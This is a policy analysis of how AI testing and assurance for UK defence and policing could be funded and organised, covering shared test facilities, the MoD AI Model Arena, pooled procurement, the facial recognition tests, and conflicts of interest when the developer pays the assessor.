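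Suppose a test facility costs £2 million a year to keep open. If five firms each built one, they would spend £10 million a year between them to run 20 tests. A single shared site could run the same tests for £2 million.

Customers can share test facilities too. Karner and colleagues report plans for a national centre for AI and policing, with a laboratory for testing and assurance, which could save individual police forces from building their own. They also expect the staff of a shared laboratory to become expert in defence and security uses. Each organisation could then leave most testing to the laboratory and add only the tests its own requirements call for.

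Test data is especially worth sharing. The 1,196 sightings needed to check the drone in four kinds of weather could also be used to test other maritime classifiers. But every score a developer receives reveals a little about the hidden pictures, so a developer that can resubmit its model many times could tune it to those pictures without seeing them. The facility would therefore have to keep collecting new pictures, which adds to its running costs.

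### Who pays when the facility is empty

The facility's £2 million cost is due whether or not anyone books a test. If 20 users share it, each pays £100,000, but if there are only five, each pays £400,000. Full-cost charging therefore raises the price when users are few and the facility most needs to attract more.

Suppose 20 projects want a test, and each test adds £20,000 in staff time, fuel and boat hire. The projects value their tests at £230,000, £220,000 and so on down to £40,000. The manager expects all 20 and charges £120,000 each, but only 12 projects think the test is worth that much. Dividing the £2 million among 12 and adding the £20,000 raises the price to about £187,000, and seven more drop out. The remaining five would have to pay £420,000 each, so they drop out too. No single price would cover the cost. The closest is £130,000, which attracts 11 projects and, after the £20,000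 per test, leaves £1.21 million towards the £2 million.

Yet the facility is worth having, because the 20 tests are worth £2.7 million to the projects and cost £2.4 million, including the cost of keeping the site open. If each user pays only the extra £20,000, all the tests go ahead, but £2 million has to come from a central budget every year.

Such a low price makes it hard to tell whether the subsidy is worthwhile. If each test were worth £18,000 less to its project, all 20 projects would still book, but the site would cost £60,000 a year more than the tests were worth. Officials would have to find out what the tests achieved, such as how many faults they caught, rather than count bookings.

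### How the Pentagon divides the bill

The United States has used a version of extra-cost charging at its major military test ranges for about twenty years. Under the rules in the US Department of Defense's *Major Range and Test Facility Base (MRTFB)* (2016), a defence programme that uses a range pays only its direct costs, such as labour, materials, electricity and anything the test destroys. Congress funds the overheads, including security, rent, routine calibration and the replacement of obsolete equipment, through the range's own budget. If the invented facility followed these rules, a military project would pay £20,000 for its test and the facility's budget would cover the £2 million.

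Users from outside the department, including contractors, private companies and allied governments, also pay the direct costs, and the range commander may charge them a share of the overheads. A commander who does not must absorb the difference, because the rules forbid increasing the range's appropriation to cover it. Some ranges are financed by customer payments through working capital funds, and these must set prices that recover the full cost.

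A private assessor can therefore pay less for range time when it is hired by a defence buyer than when it is hired by an AI developer. If a defence contract includes range time as a government-furnished service, the range charges the assessor as it would charge the contracting agency, usually for direct costs only. An assessor working for an AI developer would normally count as an outside user and might have to pay overheads as well.

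The US Congress laid the basis for this system in the *Bob Stump National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002). Section 232 set an objective of "institutional funding" for test facilities and defined direct and indirect costs at the ranges. The US Department of Defense's *Major Range and Test Facilities* (2005) capped charges to defence users at direct costs and cited a policy of paying all overheads from direct appropriations starting in fiscal year 2006. Edwards Air Force Base (2025) still charges testing programmes for direct costs on this basis.

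The US Congress probably wanted to stop project managers from saving money by testing less. The Department of Defense gives a similar reason in its rules, which are meant to make testing efficient and fair to all the services without "inhibiting legitimate and valid testing". The Senate's version of section 232 had a heading about transferring testing funds from programme accounts. This also fits, since such a transfer would work much like ring-fencing.

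### The AI Model Arena

The closest British equivalent for AI is the AI Model Arena, which DAIC announced as a pilot in November 2025. Advai developed it with DAIC and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* gives the Arena's main aims as finding the best models faster, passing them on to the ministry's innovation programmes, and showing industry which problems defence most wants to solve. The Arena grew out of Advai's work with the Royal Navy and a Home Office data unit, in which the ministry first ran its own side-by-side tests of several suppliers' models.

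*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), an article for Advai, describes how the arena works. Advai and a military customer choose a task, such as recognising objects in video, and design tests to produce the evidence needed for a purchase. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model is tested in the same way. The results appear on a dashboard with a live leaderboard. The ministry plans to take up to 100 suppliers through successive rounds of elimination and give them feedback to help them improve their models. Suppliers can use open-source data or data from the ministry, according to DSEI Gateway News.

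The Arena measures performance, reliability, robustness and security. For the drone's classifier, performance might mean the share of vessels it finds. Reliability is whether it behaves consistently in normal conditions, and robustness is whether it stays consistent at the edge of its domain, perhaps with spray on the lens. Security is how well it resists deliberate attacks, such as a painted pattern that makes a patrol craft look like a fishing boat.

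Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. If a pilot of one system cost £200,000, this would at best mean less than £10,000 per model. That is plausible for software, because running one more model through an existing test costs little. But Advai sells the Arena, and there seem to be no independent figures.

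The ministry has not said whether it will charge suppliers to enter the Arena. Public money will probably pay for the platform, and suppliers will pay only to prepare their models. An entry fee would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of the Arena as a "front door" for small companies.

The Arena went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. In September it opened a competition for software that lets autonomous drones in a swarm recognise military objects on land. The competition has three stages, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*. The first ran from 16 September to 11 October and tested how well the models performed. Suppliers that got through were to spend about two weeks working with military users on more realistic data, and those selected after that would continue development in early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*,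 a commercial copy of the tender, values the competition at £2.5 million. Most of that money is probably for developing the software rather than testing it. No results appear to have been published by early December.

The Arena has continued beyond its pilot, but competitions do not guarantee it an income. If each sponsor had to cover the platform's running costs, a year with few competitions would bring back the problem of the £400,000 test. CSIS recommends making the Arena permanent, with ring-fenced funding, more military tasks and secure sites for classified work. Dstl would provide the secure sites, and the procurement organisation would buy extra testing capacity where the Arena fell short. CSIS does not estimate the cost of these proposals.

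CSIS also wants to connect the Arena to checks on systems already in service. A model's Arena results would become its baseline, and the model would be evaluated again if it fell below that baseline in service. The drone's classifier, for example, might return to the Arena after performing poorly over a summer. These repeat evaluations would give the Arena more regular use than competitions alone.

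### MITRE and NATO laboratories

Karner and colleagues give two foreign examples of public laboratories that could assure AI for defence and security. One is the AI Assurance Lab at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. Its main users are therefore federal agencies, which also provide most of MITRE's income. The other is an AI laboratory at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. NATO's centres of excellence get their money mainly from sponsoring countries, not from the alliance's common budget. This centre studies propaganda and influence campaigns, so it would be better suited to testing software that detects fake accounts than to testing a patrol drone.

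Neither laboratory is an obvious place for a private assessor to rent. Karner and colleagues give no fees or terms of access for either. An outside firm would probably need a government sponsor at MITRE and a member state's support at the NATO centre. The American ranges are a more useful model because they have published rules on what an outsider pays.

### Queues

Karner and colleagues point out that a shared facility becomes a bottleneck if it cannot meet demand. It can become one well before it is full. Suppose each test takes two weeks and the site can run 25 a year. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is *L* × *u* / (2(1 − *u*)), where *L* is the length of a test and *u* is the share of capacity in use. With five tests a year, the average wait is less than two days. With 20 it is four weeks, and with 24 it is 24 weeks, almost twice as long as the ministry's three-month fast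 track.

Some idle time is therefore useful because it keeps the wait short. An official who sees an empty range and cuts its budget may remove the spare capacity that lets an urgent project book at short notice. Subsidised prices lengthen queues by attracting projects that could manage without a test. Higher prices in busy months would discourage some of them. The American ranges also make users pay the direct costs of tests they cancel, so booking a place just in case carries some financial risk.

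Queues should be a smaller problem for software. The ministry says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once, and it can rent or buy more computers if demand grows. Adding another stretch of coast or more staff with security clearance would be much harder.

### Tests that leave out the military system

A national laboratory that serves the whole economy may give defence little attention. Karner and colleagues warn that such a laboratory could check commercial models one at a time and miss the risks of combining them with other equipment. The government's new Centre for AI Measurement could face this problem, since defence is only one of its many possible users. A budget reserved for defence would help, because the laboratory would lose money if it ignored military work.

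The Arena starts from military tasks, which avoids the first difficulty but not the second. Karner and colleagues say that AI built into vehicles or larger systems is hard to test in this way. Suppose the drone's classifier finds 95% of vessels when tested alone, but the data link loses one sighting in ten and a tired operator overlooks one in ten of the rest. The whole system then catches about 77% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though the classifier's score was accurate. The later stages of the September competition should help by giving suppliers feedback from live exercises, but the ministry will still need to test the finished drones.

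People can also change how they use the software after the test. Hogan Lovells illustrates this with a fictional tool that sorts sensor data for analysts. A contractor feeds the tool's output into another system, and soon the tool is helping to decide where a drone goes. It could have passed every test of sorting data without anyone checking whether it was fit for this new job. The law firm thinks evaluations like the Arena's can reveal some problems early but cannot settle those that appear once people rely on a tool in operations.

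The ministry presents the Arena as a first filter, with fuller tests to follow before deployment. But in the same announcement it predicts that automated evaluation will eventually give the same insight as more intensive methods. That may come true for a model that works alone on a server. However, a project manager who treated an Arena score as final approval for the drone would save the cost of a sea trial but learn nothing about the data link.

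### Competition from a subsidised laboratory

Assurance firms have reason to worry that subsidised shared facilities would undercut them. Suppose a private assessor must charge £120,000 for a test to cover its team and secure room. A public laboratory with its own testers could charge £20,000 for the same test because a central budget pays for its building and equipment. The firm would lose the customer even if the laboratory were no more efficient.

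The danger is much smaller if the laboratory rents out its rooms, computers and data but leaves the assessment to outside firms. The assessor could then pay £20,000 for the facility and £50,000 for a month of its team's time. If it still charged £120,000, it would have £50,000 left to help pay the team between contracts. Newcomers would not need their own secure premises, so more firms could compete and the price would probably fall. But a firm that had already built a secure room would lose some of its advantage and might reasonably object.

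American procurement rules have long restricted government-funded research centres, such as those MITRE runs, from bidding against private companies for federal work. This protects private assessors in open competitions, but an agency can still give work directly to the centre it sponsors.

No study appears to have measured whether public AI laboratories take work away from private assessors. Some public testing in Britain, such as the police's facial recognition tests, has created work for private assessors. Advai has also received work from the Arena, though that contract does little for its competitors. CSIS's proposal to buy extra testing capacity would spread the money more widely if the ministry invited several firms to bid.

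The Arena's feedback could also reduce demand for private assessments, because developers that learn about their models' weaknesses from the ministry may see less reason to pay someone else to look for them. But a developer that comes 60th out of 100 on security has a strong incentive to hire an expert before the next round. After each competition, the ministry could find out which happens more often by asking suppliers whether they had paid for outside testing and whether they planned to do so again.

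## The case for pooled procurement

Ten police forces that share a test site can still pay for the same test ten times. If they all want software that transcribes emergency calls, they will have most of the same questions, such as how often it gets names wrong and how accurately it transcribes strong accents. Forces that don't talk to one another will each write a specification, find an assessor and pay for a test. Each order may also be too small to keep an assessor in business. An £80,000 test would pay the invented firm's team for about seven weeks.

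Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that silos within government left defence and security bodies unaware of what their peers had learned about assurance. Karner and colleagues suggest that these bodies pool their resources to make up for a lack of funding, but do not specify who would sign the contracts or how the members would split the cost.

### What pooling saves

Suppose ten bodies use the same software and each pays £80,000 to have it tested, for a total of £800,000. If they instead shared one £80,000 test and each paid £15,000 for a local check, the total would be £230,000, a saving of 71%.

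The saving is much smaller if the bodies use the software in very different ways. If only a fifth of the work is common, they pay £16,000 once for that part and £64,000 each for the rest. The total is £656,000, a saving of £144,000 or 18%. If negotiating and managing the pool cost £150,000, the ten bodies would do better to buy separately. Pooling therefore makes most sense when many bodies use the same version of the same software for much the same job.

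In the first case, the £570,000 that buyers save is income lost to assessors. But some of the ten bodies might never have bought a test at the full price. If only two had done so, assessors would have earned £160,000, less than the £230,000 they earn from the pool. If three had, assessors would have earned £240,000, slightly more than from the pool. Pooling therefore helps assessors most where few bodies pay for outside checks today.

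### Three ways to organise a pool

Under a framework agreement, a central body vets the assessors and settles the terms, and each member then places and pays for its own orders. Members avoid repeating the legal work and the vetting, but they can still duplicate the tests. Ten members could each place an £80,000 order for the same test and spend £800,000 in total, as before. To save more, they have to find out who else wants the same test and order it together.

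Alternatively, one lead body can buy the common test and share the report with the others. This is quick because only one organisation has to decide, though it may design the test around its own needs. If the others get the report free, the lead body pays £95,000, including its local check, while the others pay £15,000 each, so each body has a reason to wait for another to go first. A ministry can solve this by paying for the common test, which may also help to keep the assessor independent of the bodies using the software.

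The third design is a common fund. Members pay in a fixed amount each year, and a board decides which tests to buy. Ten members paying £60,000 each would raise £600,000, enough to employ the invented firm's team for the year. This design gives an assessor the steadiest income, but the members have to agree on their shares. A small police force will object to paying as much as London's Metropolitan Police, and the Metropolitan Police will want more say if it pays more. If two members left, the other eight would have to pay £75,000 each to keep the team, so the fund would need members to commit for several years.

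### The Pentagon's 79 suppliers

The Pentagon tried the first design on a large scale with its 2022 purchase agreements for AI testing. Jane Pinelis, who led testing at JAIC, wanted to connect companies that had useful technology with the forces that needed it. She described that connection as both funding and a contract, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*, but the agreements provided only the contract.

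CDAO, which absorbed JAIC, sets out the terms in its *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022). Any federal agency can order tests without paying a fee to use the agreements, but it must pay for the work. Orders can total up to about $249.5 million (£185 million) over five years.

Edwards (2021) reported for the trade site GovConWire that JAIC originally expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements. It signed 79, including 44 with small businesses by its own count. The longer list gave newcomers a better chance of a place but reduced what a place was likely to be worth. Even if agencies had spent the whole $249.5 million and divided it equally, each company would have received about $630,000 (£470,000) a year, less than the annual cost of the invented firm's team. With 20 companies, each would have received about $2.5 million a year.

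Actual orders may have been very low. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* showed no spending by about April 2025, almost two-thirds of the way through the five years. Scale AI is one of the 79 companies, and its entry in HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, last modified in April 2025, shows no orders either.

These zeros are weak evidence because the same database appears to miss some orders. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) AI Data Readiness* also showed no spending under a sister scheme for preparing data. But its entry for one supplier to that scheme, *W52P1J22G0174*, shows 5% of a $249 million ceiling used, or about $12 million. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a total for the testing agreements or the number of companies that received orders.

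The ordering process may have discouraged buyers and bidders. An agency has to describe the work, do market research and estimate the cost, then invite all 79 companies to bid on any order above $3,500. If ten companies each spent $5,000 on a proposal for a $100,000 test, together they would spend half the value of the order.

Agencies could also use contracts they already had. When the US Navy ordered tests of large language models in February 2026, it used a different contract with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory is not among the 79 holders listed in Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement*.

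Ordering under the agreements ends on 26 January 2027, and the Pentagon was due to review them for renewal in their final year. It is unclear what will follow.

A British pool could avoid the worst of this by guaranteeing each assessor some work. A first order of £50,000 each would cost £200,000 for four assessors but almost £4 million for 79, so a pool that offers guarantees has to be selective. That brings back the problem of closing the market to newcomers, although the pool could reopen its list every year or two.

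### One facial recognition test, many forces

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly considered whether the software might discriminate. The UK government cites later tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) as part of the police's response to the judgment.

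The Home Office paid for the first of these tests by awarding research funding to the Metropolitan Police in August 2021. At the end of that year, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) won a contract to test the software for that force and South Wales Police (NPL, 2023). This was close to the lead-body design, and the central money removed the incentive to wait.

The test covered live recognition, searches using an existing image, and searches using a photograph an officer has just taken. For the live part, NPL used 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. Police asked each volunteer to walk past the cameras ten times during real deployments, among members of the public. NPL also had about 180,000 custody photographs to fill out the watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* reports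 that a company called Ingenium supported the work and that both forces resumed using the technology after seeing the results.

When national policing bodies commissioned a test of rival software made by the Israeli company Corsight, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the software on the material collected in 2022, so the volunteers, filming and photographs did not have to be paid for again. The results are in NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The prices of the two tests do not seem to be public, but the second was probably much cheaper than starting again.

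The Corsight results also show that each force still has much to check for itself. The software raises an alert when two faces match closely enough to meet a threshold the force chooses. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist, and NPL considered it equitable, meaning it treated demographic groups broadly alike. At 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, NPL did not consider it equitable, because false alerts varied significantly between groups and were too frequent in the worst-affected one.

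A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. At the threshold of 55, about one person in 5,700 triggered a false alert with 18,000 faces on the list, and one in 57,000 with 1,800. A force that scanned 34,000 people in a day could expect six false alerts with the longer list, but probably one or none with the shorter.

The location also made a difference. The software found 93% of the watchlist volunteers one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% another day in Oxford Street. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, so a force that plans to use the cameras on wet winter evenings needs its own check.

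### Borrowing the wrong result

Devon & Cornwall and Dorset Police's *Equality Impact Assessment Report* (2026) relies on an NPL finding of no significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. The two forces plan to use 0.64, which leaves a margin for error. The 0.6 figure matches NPL's result for software from NEC, the supplier in the first test, so the forces' reasoning holds only if they use that software or if NPL found the same for the software they do use.

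Essex Police cited the same threshold while using Corsight's software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment*. As of January 2025, the force had neither done nor commissioned any formal testing. It had also relied on a supplier's figure from one-to-one checks, like those at a passport gate, although the police compare each face with a whole watchlist.

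Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. The force reported one false positive in 1.7 million scanned faces, which led to no arrest, and said that NPL had agreed to run further tests. Corsight called the article's facts partial and misleading but did not say which. NPL's later results suggest that 0.6 may have been a reasonable setting for Corsight's software, if the force used a similar version and the two scales match. The force could not have known this when it borrowed the number.

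A pool could prevent this mistake cheaply if its reports started with the software version, threshold, watchlist size and conditions tested, and each member checked that its own system matched before relying on the result. That check would be a sensible use of part of the £15,000 for local work.

### PoliceAI

On 10 June 2026 the Home Office launched PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing that Karner and colleagues described when it was still planned. It has £75 million over three years to develop, test and spread AI tools across the 43 forces in England and Wales. Its models will go through independent tests for accuracy and bias, based on the approach used for live facial recognition, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

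The centre launched with a budget of £75 million, £40 million less than the figure published in January in Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). The reason is unclear, but the £75 million is part of a wider £140 million AI programme, so the Home Office may have divided the money differently.

There also appears to be no separate budget for testing. The £75 million also has to support pilots and work on AI-enabled crime. If the centre spent 2% of it on tests, that would be £1.5 million, enough for 18 common tests at £80,000 each or for the invented firm's team for two and a half years. The centre could soon buy a common test, because it is trying out tools for sorting digital evidence in up to ten forces before offering them to all forces in 2027. It has also promised a public registry of the AI tools that police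 use, which would help forces find others with the same software.

Pooling may soon go further, because the government wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced in November that MPs would examine the plan. If one body buys one system for every force, it would be natural to use a single common test. But an assessor that loses the testing contract will have no other force to approach. A central programme can also fail every force at once. The committee notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database failed because they did not meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality.

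### Different risks and secret systems

Members of a pool may disagree about how strict the common test should be. Karner and colleagues found that attitudes to risk vary between police forces, and that the armed forces may accept more risk when they need an advantage in war. In the drone example, a 95% standard takes 59 sightings and a 99% standard takes 299. If the pool always chose the stricter test, every member would have to pay for the standard that the most cautious members want. The pool could instead buy the first 59 sightings together and let the members that want the stricter test pay for the other 240.

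Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an intelligence agency may not want other bodies to know which model it uses. It can still read a common report on a commercial model and do the secret tests itself. If one of the ten bodies in the first example stayed out of the pool, the other nine would pay only slightly more, about £23,900 each instead of £23,000. The agency's absence would matter much more if only its specialists knew how to design the test.

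### When the common test is wrong

A pool that relies on one assessor also shares that assessor's mistakes. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If ten bodies buy separate tests and keep the results to themselves, on average one will unknowingly field the faulty system. If they share one test, there is a 10% chance that all ten will. The average number affected is the same, but when all ten are affected, no unaffected body can step in while the others withdraw the software.

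British police already share this kind of risk, because every force uses the same software to search the Police National Database for faces. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test it in winter 2023. According to DIGIT, in a limited set of circumstances the software produced false matches for 5.5% of searches involving Black people and 4.0% involving Asian people, against 0.04% for white people. One test revealed the problem for every force, which is a strong argument for pooling.

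However, the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. A pool's rules should therefore specify who receives unfavourable results and how soon.

The ten bodies could guard against an assessor's mistakes by paying a different firm another £80,000 for a second common test. If the two firms' mistakes were independent, the chance of the fault being missed would fall to 1%. The total cost would rise to £310,000, still £490,000 less than ten separate tests, and a second assessor would have some income.

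Two assessors' mistakes would be less independent if both used the same data. NPL's facial recognition material supports comparisons between Asian, Black and white people, but only 24 of the 401 volunteers belonged to mixed or other ethnic groups. Every test that uses the material could miss a bias against those groups, whichever firm runs it. A second assessor would need to recruit its own volunteers and film them in worse weather, which would probably cost more than £80,000 the first time but less for each later test.

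## Whether the payer influences the findings

A second assessor protects buyers against honest mistakes, but it helps less if both assessors have a reason to overlook the same fault. Suppose the developer of a patrol drone's classifier hires an assessor, who finds that it fails at dusk. If the assessor reports this, the developer may hire a different one next time. If the assessor passes the classifier anyway, the ministry may not discover the fault for years.

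Supporters of supplier fees argue that an assessor has more to lose by wrongly passing a product than by displeasing a client, because its reports sell only while buyers trust them and an accreditation body can put it out of business. Critics reply that buyers seldom learn whether a report was accurate, while developers see at once whether it was favourable and will return to assessors who pass their products. Some interviewees told Karner and colleagues that suppliers who vouch for the safety of their own products are marking their own homework. The two sides disagree about how much difference it makes when the supplier pays an outside assessor instead.

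### When a false pass pays

Let *R* be the future fees an assessor loses by honestly failing a client, *p* the chance that someone exposes a false pass, and *L* what exposure would cost the assessor. The assessor has a financial incentive to give a false pass when *R* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *R* is £300,000, *p* is 5% and *L* is £2 million, the expected loss from a false pass is only £100,000, less than the fees lost by failing the client. To remove the incentive, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 15% or the cost of exposure to £6 million.

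Random assignment reduces *R*, because a developer that doesn't choose its assessor can't punish it by leaving. If a common fund pays the assessor a fixed fee, the developer can't make payment depend on the result or bargain the price down until the assessor skips tests. A fee that leaves a reasonable profit also raises *L*, because it makes the right to do such work more valuable. Re-checks by another tester raise *p*.

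| Arrangement | *R* | *p* | *L* | Expected penalty | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | £300,000 | 5% | £2 million | £100,000 | Yes |
| Re-checks on a fifth of tests, exposing half the false passes they cover | £300,000 | 14.5% | £2 million | £290,000 | Yes, just |
| Re-checks on a fifth of tests, exposing all the false passes they cover | £300,000 | 24% | £2 million | £480,000 | No |
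| The same thorough re-checks, for a firm with £500,000 to lose | £300,000 | 24% | £500,000 | £120,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment at a fixed fee | About £0 | 5% | £2 million | £100,000 | No |

Penalties work badly on small firms because a company can't lose more than it has. Many specialist assurance firms are small, so reducing *R* may matter more for them than threatening them with fines.

The reputation argument depends heavily on how many clients an assessor has. Suppose an assessor has *N* clients, all worth the same, and all would leave if a false pass were exposed. An assessor that honestly fails a client loses that client, while one that gives a false pass has a probability *p* of losing all *N*. Honesty is then more profitable only if *N* is greater than 1/*p*, whatever the fees. At a 5% chance of exposure the assessor needs more than 20 clients, and at 24% it needs at least five.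 The assumption that every client would leave favours the supporters' case, because some developers may prefer an assessor known for leniency.

A firm that would close without its next contract is under the most pressure to pass a system that should fail. Reporting the failure would certainly close the firm, while a false pass would do so only if someone found out. The invented assurance firm would face this choice during its 18-month wait for a follow-on contract. Unsteady funding therefore threatens honest findings as well as the supply of assessors.

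Some leniency is unintentional. An assessor has to decide which conditions to sample and whether a blurred boat counts as a sighting, and one who likes the client may resolve every doubt in its favour. Penalties do little to deter this kind of leniency, because the assessor believes the report is accurate.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this dispute comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants have hired and paid the auditors themselves. On paper, the scheme had most of the safeguards that supporters of supplier fees rely on. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

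For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a study of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900), enough for proper measurements and a modest profit. Plants that chose their own auditors paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close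 their readings were to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The colleges also checked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors, without warning those auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

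The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the whole drop.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly through cleaner waste water at the dirtiest sites, which faced the harshest penalties. But the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

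Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they could not establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not assigned it at random. Higher fees alone would probably not have worked. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which better pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

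Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for one of the study's funders, that the low market price had also led many of the best-regarded auditors to cut back or close their audit work, because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit. The report's early results from a parallel trial show that doubling government inspections from two to four a year did not significantly reduce pollution.

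Reputation did seem to have some effect in this market. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 auditors whom plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen gave readings that were too low on average, but some were close to the truth. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be chance. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to convince the regulator that they had nothing to hide. A good AI developer might choose a strict assessor for the same reason, which would leave the lenient assessors to the developers whose products most need checking.

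Many plants also hired environmental consultants, at a higher average price than an audit. An AI assessor that sells consultancy to the developers it tests would risk losing consultancy income as well as test fees if it failed one of them. The American cybersecurity scheme addresses this risk by requiring a three-year gap between advising a contractor and assessing it.

### Would the results carry over to classified AI?

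The auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented readings, and nothing suggests that British AI assessors do the same. If British assessors cheat less, the new rules would have less to correct. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

The underlying problem also occurs in richer and more closely watched markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The two agencies' payment models are close to supplier-pays and buyer-pays, although the comparison was not an experiment.

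Re-checks would be harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. If the pass mark were 59 sightings without a miss, a classifier that finds 99% of vessels would pass about 55% of the time. Two honest assessors using fresh sightings would therefore disagree almost half the time, so a single disagreement would not prove that either was biased. The engineering colleges could compare thousands of readings and look for a pattern, but a defence assessor might complete only a few tests a year.

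The ministry could avoid this problem by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the customer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This is awkward with a factory chimney but fairly easy with software. For example, the ministry could occasionally submit a classifier that it had altered to ignore small red boats. An assessor that missed an obvious fault would have to explain why, and if assessors couldn't tell which products had been altered, they would have to test them all properly.

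The small number of cleared assessors is a more serious obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, so the regulator could have struck one off without stopping the audits. If only two firms had the clearances to test the drone, the ministry could hardly ban either, and both would know it. The penalty *L* might be £2 million in the rules but close to nothing in practice. Random assignment would still stop developers from choosing their assessors, but it might assign a specialist in language models to test a ship classifier. The ministry would have to draw from the firms competent in each type of system, which could leave only one eligible firm.

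Few outsiders can read a classified report, so rivals, journalists and academics can't expose a false one. But the ministry will operate the system itself and may discover a fault while using it, if someone compares failures with the original test report.

Published research on AI assurance does not establish how much the payer influences the findings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* tried its framework on only two systems, too few to compare payers. No experiment like Gujarat's appears to exist for AI assessors. The ministry could run one by giving the same models, with faults planted in them, to assessors hired by developers and to assessors it had assigned.

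### Boeing's employees and the aircraft regulator

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner involved a sharper conflict of interest than any supplier-paid assessor faces. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows selected Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check the company's designs on the regulator's behalf. Boeing still pays them, so a representative who upset the company could lose their job, whereas an outside assessor would risk losing one client.

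Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that the FAA's arrangement with Boeing created "inherent conflicts of interest" that had endangered passengers.

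The committee's staff documented four instances in which representatives failed to serve the FAA's interests, though not all of this conduct broke the FAA's rules. In 2013 one representative agreed that Boeing should not emphasise MCAS as a new function, because the company feared extra cost, certification work and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he found catastrophic, but the staff found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA. Another did not tell the FAA that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work.

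An internal Boeing survey in 2016 suggests why people kept quiet. Of the representatives who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was unlikely to notice a problem unaided, because its Boeing office had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee 1,500 representatives.

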